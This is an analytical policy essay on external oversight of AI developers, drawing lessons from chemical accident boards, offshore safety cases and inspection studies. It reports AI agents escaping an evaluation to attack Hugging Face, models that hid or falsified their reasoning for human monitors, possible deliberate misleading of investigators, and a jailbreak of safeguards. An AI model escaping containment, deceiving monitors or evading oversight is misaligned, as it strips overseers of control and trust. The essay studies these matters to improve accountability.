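CSB staff stay in contact with everyone who receives a recommendation, and only a board vote can close one. The CSB publishes each recommendation's status. The table shows how many it had closed from three recent investigations.

| Accident | Date of report | Closed: company | Closed: government bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen sulfide release, Aghorn, Texas | May 2021 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
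| Chemical fire, Bio-Lab, Louisiana | April 2023 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Ammonia release, Cuisine Solutions, Virginia | September 2025 | 0 of 4 | None issued |

Companies had completed nine of 15 recommendations and government bodies two of four. These numbers are too small to show which group responds better, and recipients have had the least time to act on the newest recommendations. The content of a recommendation probably matters more than who received it. The two that government bodies completed were for OSHA to issue a safety bulletin and for a Texas agency to send a notice to oil and gas operators. The two still open would require much more work. One is for EPA to carry out five reforms, including new rules or guidance on natural hazards, and the other is for Louisiana to impose new duties on chemical plants in hurricane-prone areas.

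The CSB can close a recommendation that a company hasn't completed. After a fire at an Evergreen Packaging paper mill in North Carolina, the CSB closed all three of its recommendations to the company as "no longer applicable," a category for cases such as a destroyed plant or a company that has gone out of business. The CSB's summary therefore lists 100% of Evergreen's recommendations as closed, the same figure as for Aghorn, which carried out its recommendations.

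One of the completed Bio-Lab recommendations is very close to a binding action. The CSB asked the company to assign every item from a hazard analysis to a suitable person with a deadline for evaluating it, record the reasons for changing or rejecting any item, track each item until it was resolved, and audit the system. The CSB accepted the result, so it can sometimes get a company to build such a system even though it has no power to order one. But Bio-Lab had just had a fire and a public investigation, and a company that has had neither would feel less pressure.

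The CSB depends on Congress for its money. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing it by the end of September 2026. Congress had rejected similar proposals during Trump's first term, and the CSB was still publishing reports in 2026, including one on the Louisville explosion. If Congress closed it, OSHA could still fine companies, but no federal body would have the job of asking OSHA why it had left a gap in its rules.

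### The outside review of the Hugging Face breach

No government body has comparable powers to investigate AI accidents, so OpenAI set the terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in detail. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

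OpenAI chose the period the outside investigators could study, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with them on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The period included June 27, when on-call staff let the evaluation continue, but none of the questions concerned that decision.

The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them another set of almost 1,200, which partly overlapped with the first. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" after that. If OpenAI had stopped at the original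 two-day visit, the published account would have been substantially different, and nobody outside the company could have known.

The researchers also had very little time. Many transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 50 hours to read just one million tokens. The researchers therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

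OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general terms of the review, though METR reports that all important redactions are mentioned. More worryingly, METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and editing. The CSB doesn't have this concern because it doesn't need a chemical company's invitation to investigate. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for a disclosure that few investigators would volunteer.

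Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that a company with a financial interest in the outcome chose the investigators and decided what they saw. They quote METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, who argues that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in outsiders voluntarily.

The review did have the big advantage of speed. METR published it 44 days after the attack ended, while the CSB took more than two years to report on the 2020 Bio-Lab fire. In that time, an AI developer would have replaced the model several times.

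### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman then pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part in a pilot.

| Assessor | What it examines | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
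| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its priorities within the access agreed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

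These assessments start much earlier than the usual outside test, which examines a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose earlier in development. That is right, and OpenAI never planned to release the main model. METR's assignment looks especially useful, since models can learn bad behavior during reinforcement learning.

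The rules on publication have improved. Contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may now ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work essential to the deal.

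Some remaining restrictions affect the findings that matter most. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. If the model behind the Hugging Face attack had been part of such a pilot, the public would not have seen Transluce's findings, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would have received them in full.

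Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that on-call staff dismissed a serious alert. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would know that information was missing, but they probably wouldn't learn what the employee had reported.

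*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw, because publishing it early would help attackers, but less so for a finding that managers overlooked a warning, since nobody can exploit that.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of management, but *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. Assessors have no outside body to appeal to.

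Transluce's published terms don't state whether OpenAI may end the pilot early, but OpenAI has little need for that power because it decides on each request for more access and the pilot ends after six weeks anyway. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be negotiating that assessment at about the time it writes up the pilot. The published terms also give Transluce no power to delay a training run or a release.

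### The dispute over access

Critics soon pointed out that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system.

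Access to staff messages matters because they would probably show how people reacted to a warning. Transcripts of an agent's work can show that it broke out, but not why an engineer thought it was fine to carry on.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's and describes the pilot as a first step.

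Apollo has been more critical. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on or before December 4 that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." The article says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, but also that Apollo had earlier judged the terms too weak for a credible assessment, so it is unclear whether OpenAI withdrew promised access or never offered enough. Either way, Apollo may be unable to reach a firm conclusion, and OpenAI could then truthfully say that its assessors had found no evidence of the problem.

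Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose to run the pilot without being forced to, but thinks it does not meet Altman's commitment. Both points are fair. The pilot could develop into something better, but because it is voluntary, OpenAI could also scale it back without breaking any law.

Outside assessors have changed at least one of OpenAI's methods. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous the models could become if someone retrained them for harm. Assessors reviewed the method, and OpenAI changed the final tests in response to their comments. It also published which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the others, as OSHA expects of a chemical company that declines a recommendation. The assessors improved the evidence used in the release decision, but this doesn't show that they could have reversed it.

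### Other labs and an AI accident board

Anthropic has also let METR examine sensitive work. In November 2026, METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. According to NPR, the findings worried people in the field and led some to call for new regulation. This effect outside the company is one of the better arguments for publishing such assessments.

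Proposals for a body like the CSB are less developed. After the Hugging Face breach, METR urged AI companies to log cases of misbehaviour by agents and investigate the root causes of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR would prefer independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them. METR's plan would produce more findings but would still depend on companies' cooperation.

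California legislators have considered SB 813, a bill on "independent verification organizations," according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. A verifier checks whether a developer meets a standard, which is a different job from investigating accidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise concentrates on assessing companies' safety and security practices. Such an auditor could find a missing procedure before anything went wrong, but would not necessarily reconstruct who knew what on June 27.

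The CSB's design would need some changes to work for AI:

| Feature | CSB | Outside review of the Hugging Face breach | What an AI board would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the case | The CSB | OpenAI | The board, including near misses |
| Access to evidence | By subpoena if necessary | Whatever OpenAI agreed to provide | Subpoena, with secure access to models and logs |
| Who decides what to publish | The CSB, within limits on trade secrets | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | The board, after a short security review |
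| Duty to reply | OSHA and EPA, within 180 days | None | Developers and regulators, within days or weeks |

The first row matters because companies have to notify the CSB only of serious harm. An AI board with the same rule would not have heard about the message board in May, and perhaps not about the attack, which injured nobody. The board would also need to release urgent findings within days and publish the full report later. OpenAI released Astra eight days after the METR review came out, so even a two-week delay could make a recommendation too late for the next model.

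### Legal protection for employees

Employees can report a problem long before an investigator arrives, but most American employers can dismiss staff at any time unless a specific law forbids it. The federal workplace safety law protects people who report hazards workers face, but it is of little use to someone who thinks a model endangers the public. Securities law protects employees who report that a company has misled investors, which could include false claims about safety.

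California's SB 53 is more directly relevant because it protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting to the Attorney General, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. To be protected, employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk.

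The Hugging Face breach did far less harm than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires, but the law's protection depends on what the employee reasonably believed at the time. A monitoring specialist who feared that an unsupervised model could cause a disaster might therefore be protected, even if the damage was small. An engineer who found the same evidence while fixing an outage might not be, because safety is not part of the engineer's job. SB 53 also doesn't protect a safety specialist who goes to a newspaper.

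Large developers must also give these safety staff an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. The developer has to update whoever made the report every month on what it is doing about the concern, and inform its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This works against the incentive to keep warnings away from leaders, since directors who receive quarterly reports can't easily claim they didn't know. But the developer only has to pass on the report and its response, and that response can be to do nothing.

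The EU's general whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects staff in any role, but the reported violation must still be of a rule that applied to the company.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October tested confidence in these protections. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face breach. The three later said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI fired them for raising safety concerns, but it could still make their colleagues more cautious about speaking up, because they have to guess at the company's motives.

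Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of letting companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, and so hears from unhappy employees far more often than from satisfied ones. The general point holds even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three firings, because no outsider can check those grounds without the company's help.

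### What employees have asked for

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing together made it harder for an employer to single anyone out. But the letter asked the government, not the companies, for tools to slow development in future, so no executive had to accept or refuse a request about a particular model.

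In November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described more immediate worries to Axios. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said these models were very difficult to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

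So many sources at two rival companies are unlikely to have invented the same concern. The claim about hidden reasoning also fits OpenAI's disclosure that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. However, the sources were anonymous, and people who think the models are safe had less reason to call a reporter. The article doesn't identify a model, a test result or a safeguard that managers refused to add. It could help an outside investigator decide where to look, but a regulator couldn't base an order on it.

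In response, both companies pointed to steps they had already taken. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. EconoTimes reported that by December 4, Anthropic had also postponed its next large training run until at least January 2027 and introduced a 14-day wait before researchers could use a newly trained frontier model.

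Many of the worried employees wanted these delays, but no public evidence shows that their reports caused the delays. The Hugging Face breach, lawsuits and political pressure were also reasons to delay. In the clearest publicly known case of executives answering a specific warning, the two emails about monitoring at OpenAI, their answer was to keep to the schedule. Successful warnings may be harder to see, because an employee whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to contact a journalist.

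A company could show the effect of employee reports without naming anyone by publishing how many safety concerns staff raised in the past quarter, how many led to a change, and how long the oldest unresolved one has been waiting. The CSB already publishes the status of its recommendations, so outsiders can see that Bio-Lab has two left to finish.

### The case against compelled access

Developers have reasonable objections to laws that would require them to give outside investigators access. Details of how a company trains its models are valuable to rivals, and even a short extract of a model's reasoning can reveal something about the method. OpenAI limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts for this reason. But this objection applies only to publication, since investigators can see everything and still leave trade secrets out of a public report. OpenAI has already agreed to let Transluce give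 the unredacted version to a board committee, and a law could require developers to let a regulator see it as well.

The objection about security is stronger. Anyone with access to an unreleased model could leak it, or have their account stolen by someone who would leak it. OpenAI reduces this risk by screening Transluce's staff and making them work on its premises with its equipment. A government board could accept the same precautions, as long as it did the screening itself. If the company did the screening, it could use security as a reason to exclude an investigator it found too persistent.

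Compulsion might also make people less open. METR's team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them helpful. If the same researchers had been subpoenaed, lawyers would probably have sat in on the interviews and told them to say as little as possible. The rule that keeps the CSB's conclusions out of damages suits reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Voluntary assessments are therefore worth keeping for routine work, with legal powers in reserve for serious incidents and for companies that refuse. Even an unused subpoena power would help an assessor negotiate access, because the company would know that refusing might bring in an investigator it couldn't turn away.

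Suppose that a permanent team of ten investigators costs $5 million a year, including computing, and that the accident they might prevent would cost society $500 million. The team is worth the money to society if it lowers the yearly chance of that accident by more than one percentage point. A firm that would bear only $100 million of the loss would need a reduction of more than five points. If the team would lower the chance by three points, the firm will reasonably decide not to fund it, and society will lose $10 million a year on average.

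## Requiring permission before work proceeds

Transluce can report a problem at OpenAI but can't delay the company's work. In Britain, an operator may not run an offshore oil or gas platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case. In June 2026 the US government began to hold back AI models in a much less orderly way, and by December members of Congress had made three proposals for a regular procedure.

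### Offshore safety cases

On July 6, 1988, leaking hydrocarbons exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990) found that the day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The night shift started the pump without knowing that the valve was missing. The platform had a permit system for passing on this kind of information, but staff did not follow it properly.

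At the time of the Piper Alpha disaster, the Department of Energy was responsible for both oil production and offshore safety. Its inspector had visited the platform the month before and missed the weaknesses in the permit system. Cullen recommended moving safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had no responsibility for production, and requiring operators to show that their installations were safe. The first safety-case regulations followed in 1992.

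An operator has to show that:

- it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident
- it has assessed the risks and is controlling them as the law requires
- its management system is adequate, including its arrangements for audits

British law generally requires employers to reduce risks as far as "reasonably practicable." An employer can decline a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a fire wall would bring safety benefits worth £200,000 over the life of a platform. If the wall costs £300,000, the operator will probably have to build it, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour leaving it out. If it costs £5 million, the operator could probably decline.

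HSE's specialists question the operator and can refuse to accept the safety case. The operator of a new production platform normally has to submit the case at least six months before start-up. The operator must get HSE to accept a revised case before making a major change, and must review the whole case at least every five years. It commits an offence if it doesn't follow the procedures the case describes. Acceptance doesn't certify that the platform is safe, and the operator remains responsible if it isn't.

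Inspectors can also stop work already under way. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector who believes an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice, which can take effect immediately. The inspector doesn't have to wait for an accident or prove that the company broke a rule. The company can appeal to a tribunal, but the ban stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it. An inspector with a similar power over AI could have stopped OpenAI's evaluation on June 27 if someone had reported the alert and the law covered damage to computer systems as well as injuries.

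### How well safety cases work

No accident on a British offshore installation has come close to the severity of Piper Alpha since the regulations took effect in 1993. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they work. Piper Alpha happened in 1988, when British offshore production was only about 20 years old. If such disasters happened at random once every 20 years on average, there would still be about a 19% chance of going 33 years without one.

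Oil and gas leaks are much more common than disasters, so they make a better measure. Reported leaks have fallen substantially since the 1990s, but production has fallen too, and nobody can separate the effect of safety cases from that of newer equipment or closer inspection. An accepted safety case also didn't guarantee good maintenance. When HSE inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it found widespread problems with the upkeep of safety-critical equipment.

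A safety case can also fail completely. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case missed the danger because preparing it had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed that 30 years of flying showed the Nimrod was safe.

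BAE presented its work as complete, although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified." A reviewer could have discovered this by counting. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but this near miss did not lead to a proper reassessment of the fire risk.

The ministry that operated the Nimrod also accepted its safety case. Offshore operators face a separate regulator, so the Nimrod is stronger evidence against reviews inside a single organisation, such as the one OpenAI is building for its training runs, than against the offshore system. But paperwork can overwhelm an outside regulator too. Haddon-Cave recommended short, readable safety cases written by people who know the equipment.

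### A randomised study of inspections

Regulators usually inspect workplaces after an accident or complaint. Injuries would often fall afterwards even without an inspection, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so the fall doesn't show that the inspection worked. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

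The inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no significant effect on employment, sales or the companies' survival. This is good evidence that inspections by someone who can impose penalties make ordinary work safer, and it weakens the claim that enforcement must reduce employment.

The study can't show whether inspections prevent rare disasters. Over five years, the 409 workplaces in each group provide about 2,000 workplace-years. If a disaster happens once in 10,000 workplace-years, the expected number in each group is 0.2, so inspections could prevent every disaster without a visible difference between the groups. Injury rates are a poor substitute for disaster counts. BP's Texas City refinery reported one of the lowest injury rates in its history the year before its 2005 explosion.

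### The Fable order and the GPT-5.6 request

Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The Commerce Department had reportedly tested Fable beforehand without telling the company to hold it back, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to reveal software flaws, and Amazon's chief executive raised the finding on a call with officials. The government reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on June 12.

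The government treated OpenAI's next model differently.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access | Asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners |
| Who acted | The Commerce Secretary, with the president's approval | Two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science policy |
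| Legal authority | Export-control law | None that compelled OpenAI |
| Main concern | Use by foreign military intelligence | Hacking ability similar to that of Mythos |
| Stage | Three days after release | Before release |
| What the company did | Disabled both models for everyone | Began a limited preview on June 26 |

The order to Anthropic relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. In three opinions since 2009, it had advised that using software remotely was not an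 export if the user received no technology or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so a US government order to suspend foreigners' access also cut off Americans. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the order's legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique had exposed a few simple, known flaws that other public models could also find.

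Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the evidence, but they can judge the procedure. The government had set no threshold for the severity of safeguard failures, and the two sides reportedly began to discuss one only after the models were offline. A Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. On June 26 the department let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

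The order had a responsible company, an immediate deadline and an outside enforcer, but no trigger set in advance. Company frameworks usually define the trigger but have no outside enforcer.

OpenAI had been working with officials on the release of its next model since before Anthropic's models went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order directing agencies to set up voluntary testing before release. OpenAI could have refused the request to limit its release, but the government had just shown what it could do to a company that disagreed. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer." OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the arrangement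 as a short-term step that should not become the long-term default.

These restrictions applied to customers but not to OpenAI's internal tests. On June 27, the day after the limited preview began, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym evaluation continue. Some of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose customers the government was screening.

By October the government had developed a system that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls de facto licensing, but it had not published the framework. A developer can't easily prepare evidence to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat rival companies alike.

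In December a White House task force and AI companies set the first deadlines under a separate agreement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law.

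### Proposals pending in December 2026

The three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined his own legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and OpenAI proposed shared rules on November 30.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | At which stage | What happens on failure |
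|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The new regulator | Assessments by independent verifiers, with no binding federal safety standards | Release; the July version also covered development | The government can block the model |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Assessments by independent verifiers | Release | The developer may not release the model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The Commerce Secretary, with the department's AI testing centre | Tests by government evaluators against government standards | Internal deployment and release, with possible limits on development | The Secretary can block release |
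| Amodei's plan | The government | Risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators inside companies | Training, and before a much stronger model helps build the next | The government can block risky training |
| OpenAI's proposal | Not specified | Proof of adequate safeguards, starting with how well people can monitor the model | Development, at each agreed threshold | The developer should not proceed, but nobody has a stated power to stop it |

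The MONITOR Act comes closest to the offshore system because a developer may not proceed until the regulator approves. A power to block lets a developer proceed unless the government objects, so the government has to notice the danger in time. But the MONITOR Act requires approval only for release, so developers would not have needed permission to run the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

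The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, requiring tests before a company's own staff use a model. It would have covered the breach only if the final text treats a research evaluation as internal deployment. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), require human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models become more capable. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

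The draft legislation's sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months. If evaluators had to wait until then, the Secretary could stop a model in the meantime but would lack the people best placed to say when to do so. A developer that released a major update every ten weeks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would update its model about eight times in that period.

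Political support for the FRONTIER Act has become less certain. Three Democrats and three Republicans introduced the original bill in July (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures (Policy Gradients). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but its former Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

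Amodei's plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. This would give evaluators time to study the model before its mistakes or intentions could influence the next one. The wait would help even if the tests are poor, because some problems appear only after people have used a model for a while. Someone would still have to define "much stronger," and a developer could try to avoid the wait by making several smaller improvements.

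OpenAI's proposal would apply earliest in development, because developers would have to show that their safeguards work before pushing a model past each threshold. They would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests to judge when a model had reached a threshold. But OpenAI left open where the first threshold should be and what evidence would be enough to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Someone also needs to be able to reject a developer's safety case, and the proposal doesn't yet give anyone that power.

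### Capture and favouritism

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The concern has a sound economic basis, since a $20 million assessment would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 40% to that of a $50 million model. The usual response is to exempt small developers, as California does from some of its duties. This works as long as small developers can't build equally dangerous models, and lawmakers would have to lower the exemption threshold as training gets cheaper.

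Capture can also happen after a law passes, when a regulator comes to depend on the industry it oversees. Britain reduced this risk in offshore oil by moving safety regulation out of the department that promoted oil production. The three American proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business. Private verifiers have a similar conflict if developers can choose and pay them, since a strict verifier may lose customers. The SAFE AI Act avoids that conflict by using government evaluators.

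A government may also favour some companies over others. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting when the Fable order arrived, so it had reason to wonder whether the order was about safety. In a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei supported a government power to block dangerous models but asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." A published standard, written reasons and a quick appeal would provide much of that protection. Britain's prohibition notices show that a right of appeal doesn't have to delay an urgent stop.

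### The regulator's skills and the quality of tests

How well a permission requirement works depends on the people who grant permission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a release gate would bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity," so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

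The review staff need not be large. Suppose five developers each submit a model every ten weeks, or 26 models a year in total, and a team of eight needs six weeks to review each one. Three teams, or 24 people, could do the work if submissions arrived evenly. Hiring 24 people with the right skills would be harder, because AI companies can pay them far more than the government can.

Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Automatic approval would reward developers for submitting evidence when the regulator was busiest. If the model were automatically refused instead, it could be blocked just because the regulator was short of staff. A reasonable compromise is to allow limited use by vetted customers until the review is complete. Offshore operators allow six months for review, which would be too long for AI because the developer might have replaced the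 model by the time the regulator approved it.

A skilled regulator still needs informative tests, and current ones can miss abilities or raise false alarms. Suppose developers submit 100 models, five of which would each cause a $500 million accident. The regulator's tests catch four of the five and wrongly flag about ten of the safe ones. If holding back each of the 14 flagged models costs $50 million, the regulator prevents $2 billion in damage at a cost of $700 million. With only one dangerous model in 100, the same tests would prevent an expected $400 million in damage at a cost of more than $500 million. Mediocre tests can therefore justify a permission rule only if dangerous models are fairly common or the possible damage is very large.

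The Fable dispute shows the risk of letting officials block models before anyone has agreed on how to interpret the tests. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases, since testers can probably find some way around any model's safeguards. A better standard would measure how much harm a person could do after getting around the safeguards, and how much easier that would be than with models already on the market.

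Some things are easier for a regulator to check, such as whether a test environment has an internet connection, whether staff can shut it down quickly, and whether anyone has explained the last alert. These checks don't require predicting everything a model can do. A permission rule for risky internal tests could begin with them, much as an offshore operator has to show that its shutdown valves work but doesn't have to predict the cause of every fire.

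### Trade secrets and foreign competition

Companies also worry about what reviewers will learn. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the audits in a June draft preceding the FRONTIER Act could put trade secrets at risk. Offshore operators also show regulators confidential designs, and the precautions OpenAI takes with embedded assessors would help protect trade secrets.

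The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer, because American permission rules can't stop a developer in China from training a model or publishing its weights. How much of its lead an American developer loses depends on the type of delay. Suppose it is six months ahead of a foreign rival and each of its models must wait 30 days for approval. If it works on the next model during the wait, every release comes 30 days later, so the lead shrinks to five months and stays there.

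Requiring developers to wait before using a new model to help build its successor can set them back much more, because the delays may add up. Two waits of 75 days could use up five of the six months if the developer made little progress without the new model. Amodei's plan limits this setback by applying the wait only to much stronger models. An agreement with China to impose similar waits would limit it further, but each country would need a way to check that the other was complying.

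Unpredictable intervention also hurts American companies abroad. After the Fable order, India's prime minister expressed concern about access to American models, and the controls reportedly created an opening for Mistral, a French developer whose models customers can run themselves. A foreign customer can plan around a 30-day review with published rules, but not around an order that takes effect the same evening.
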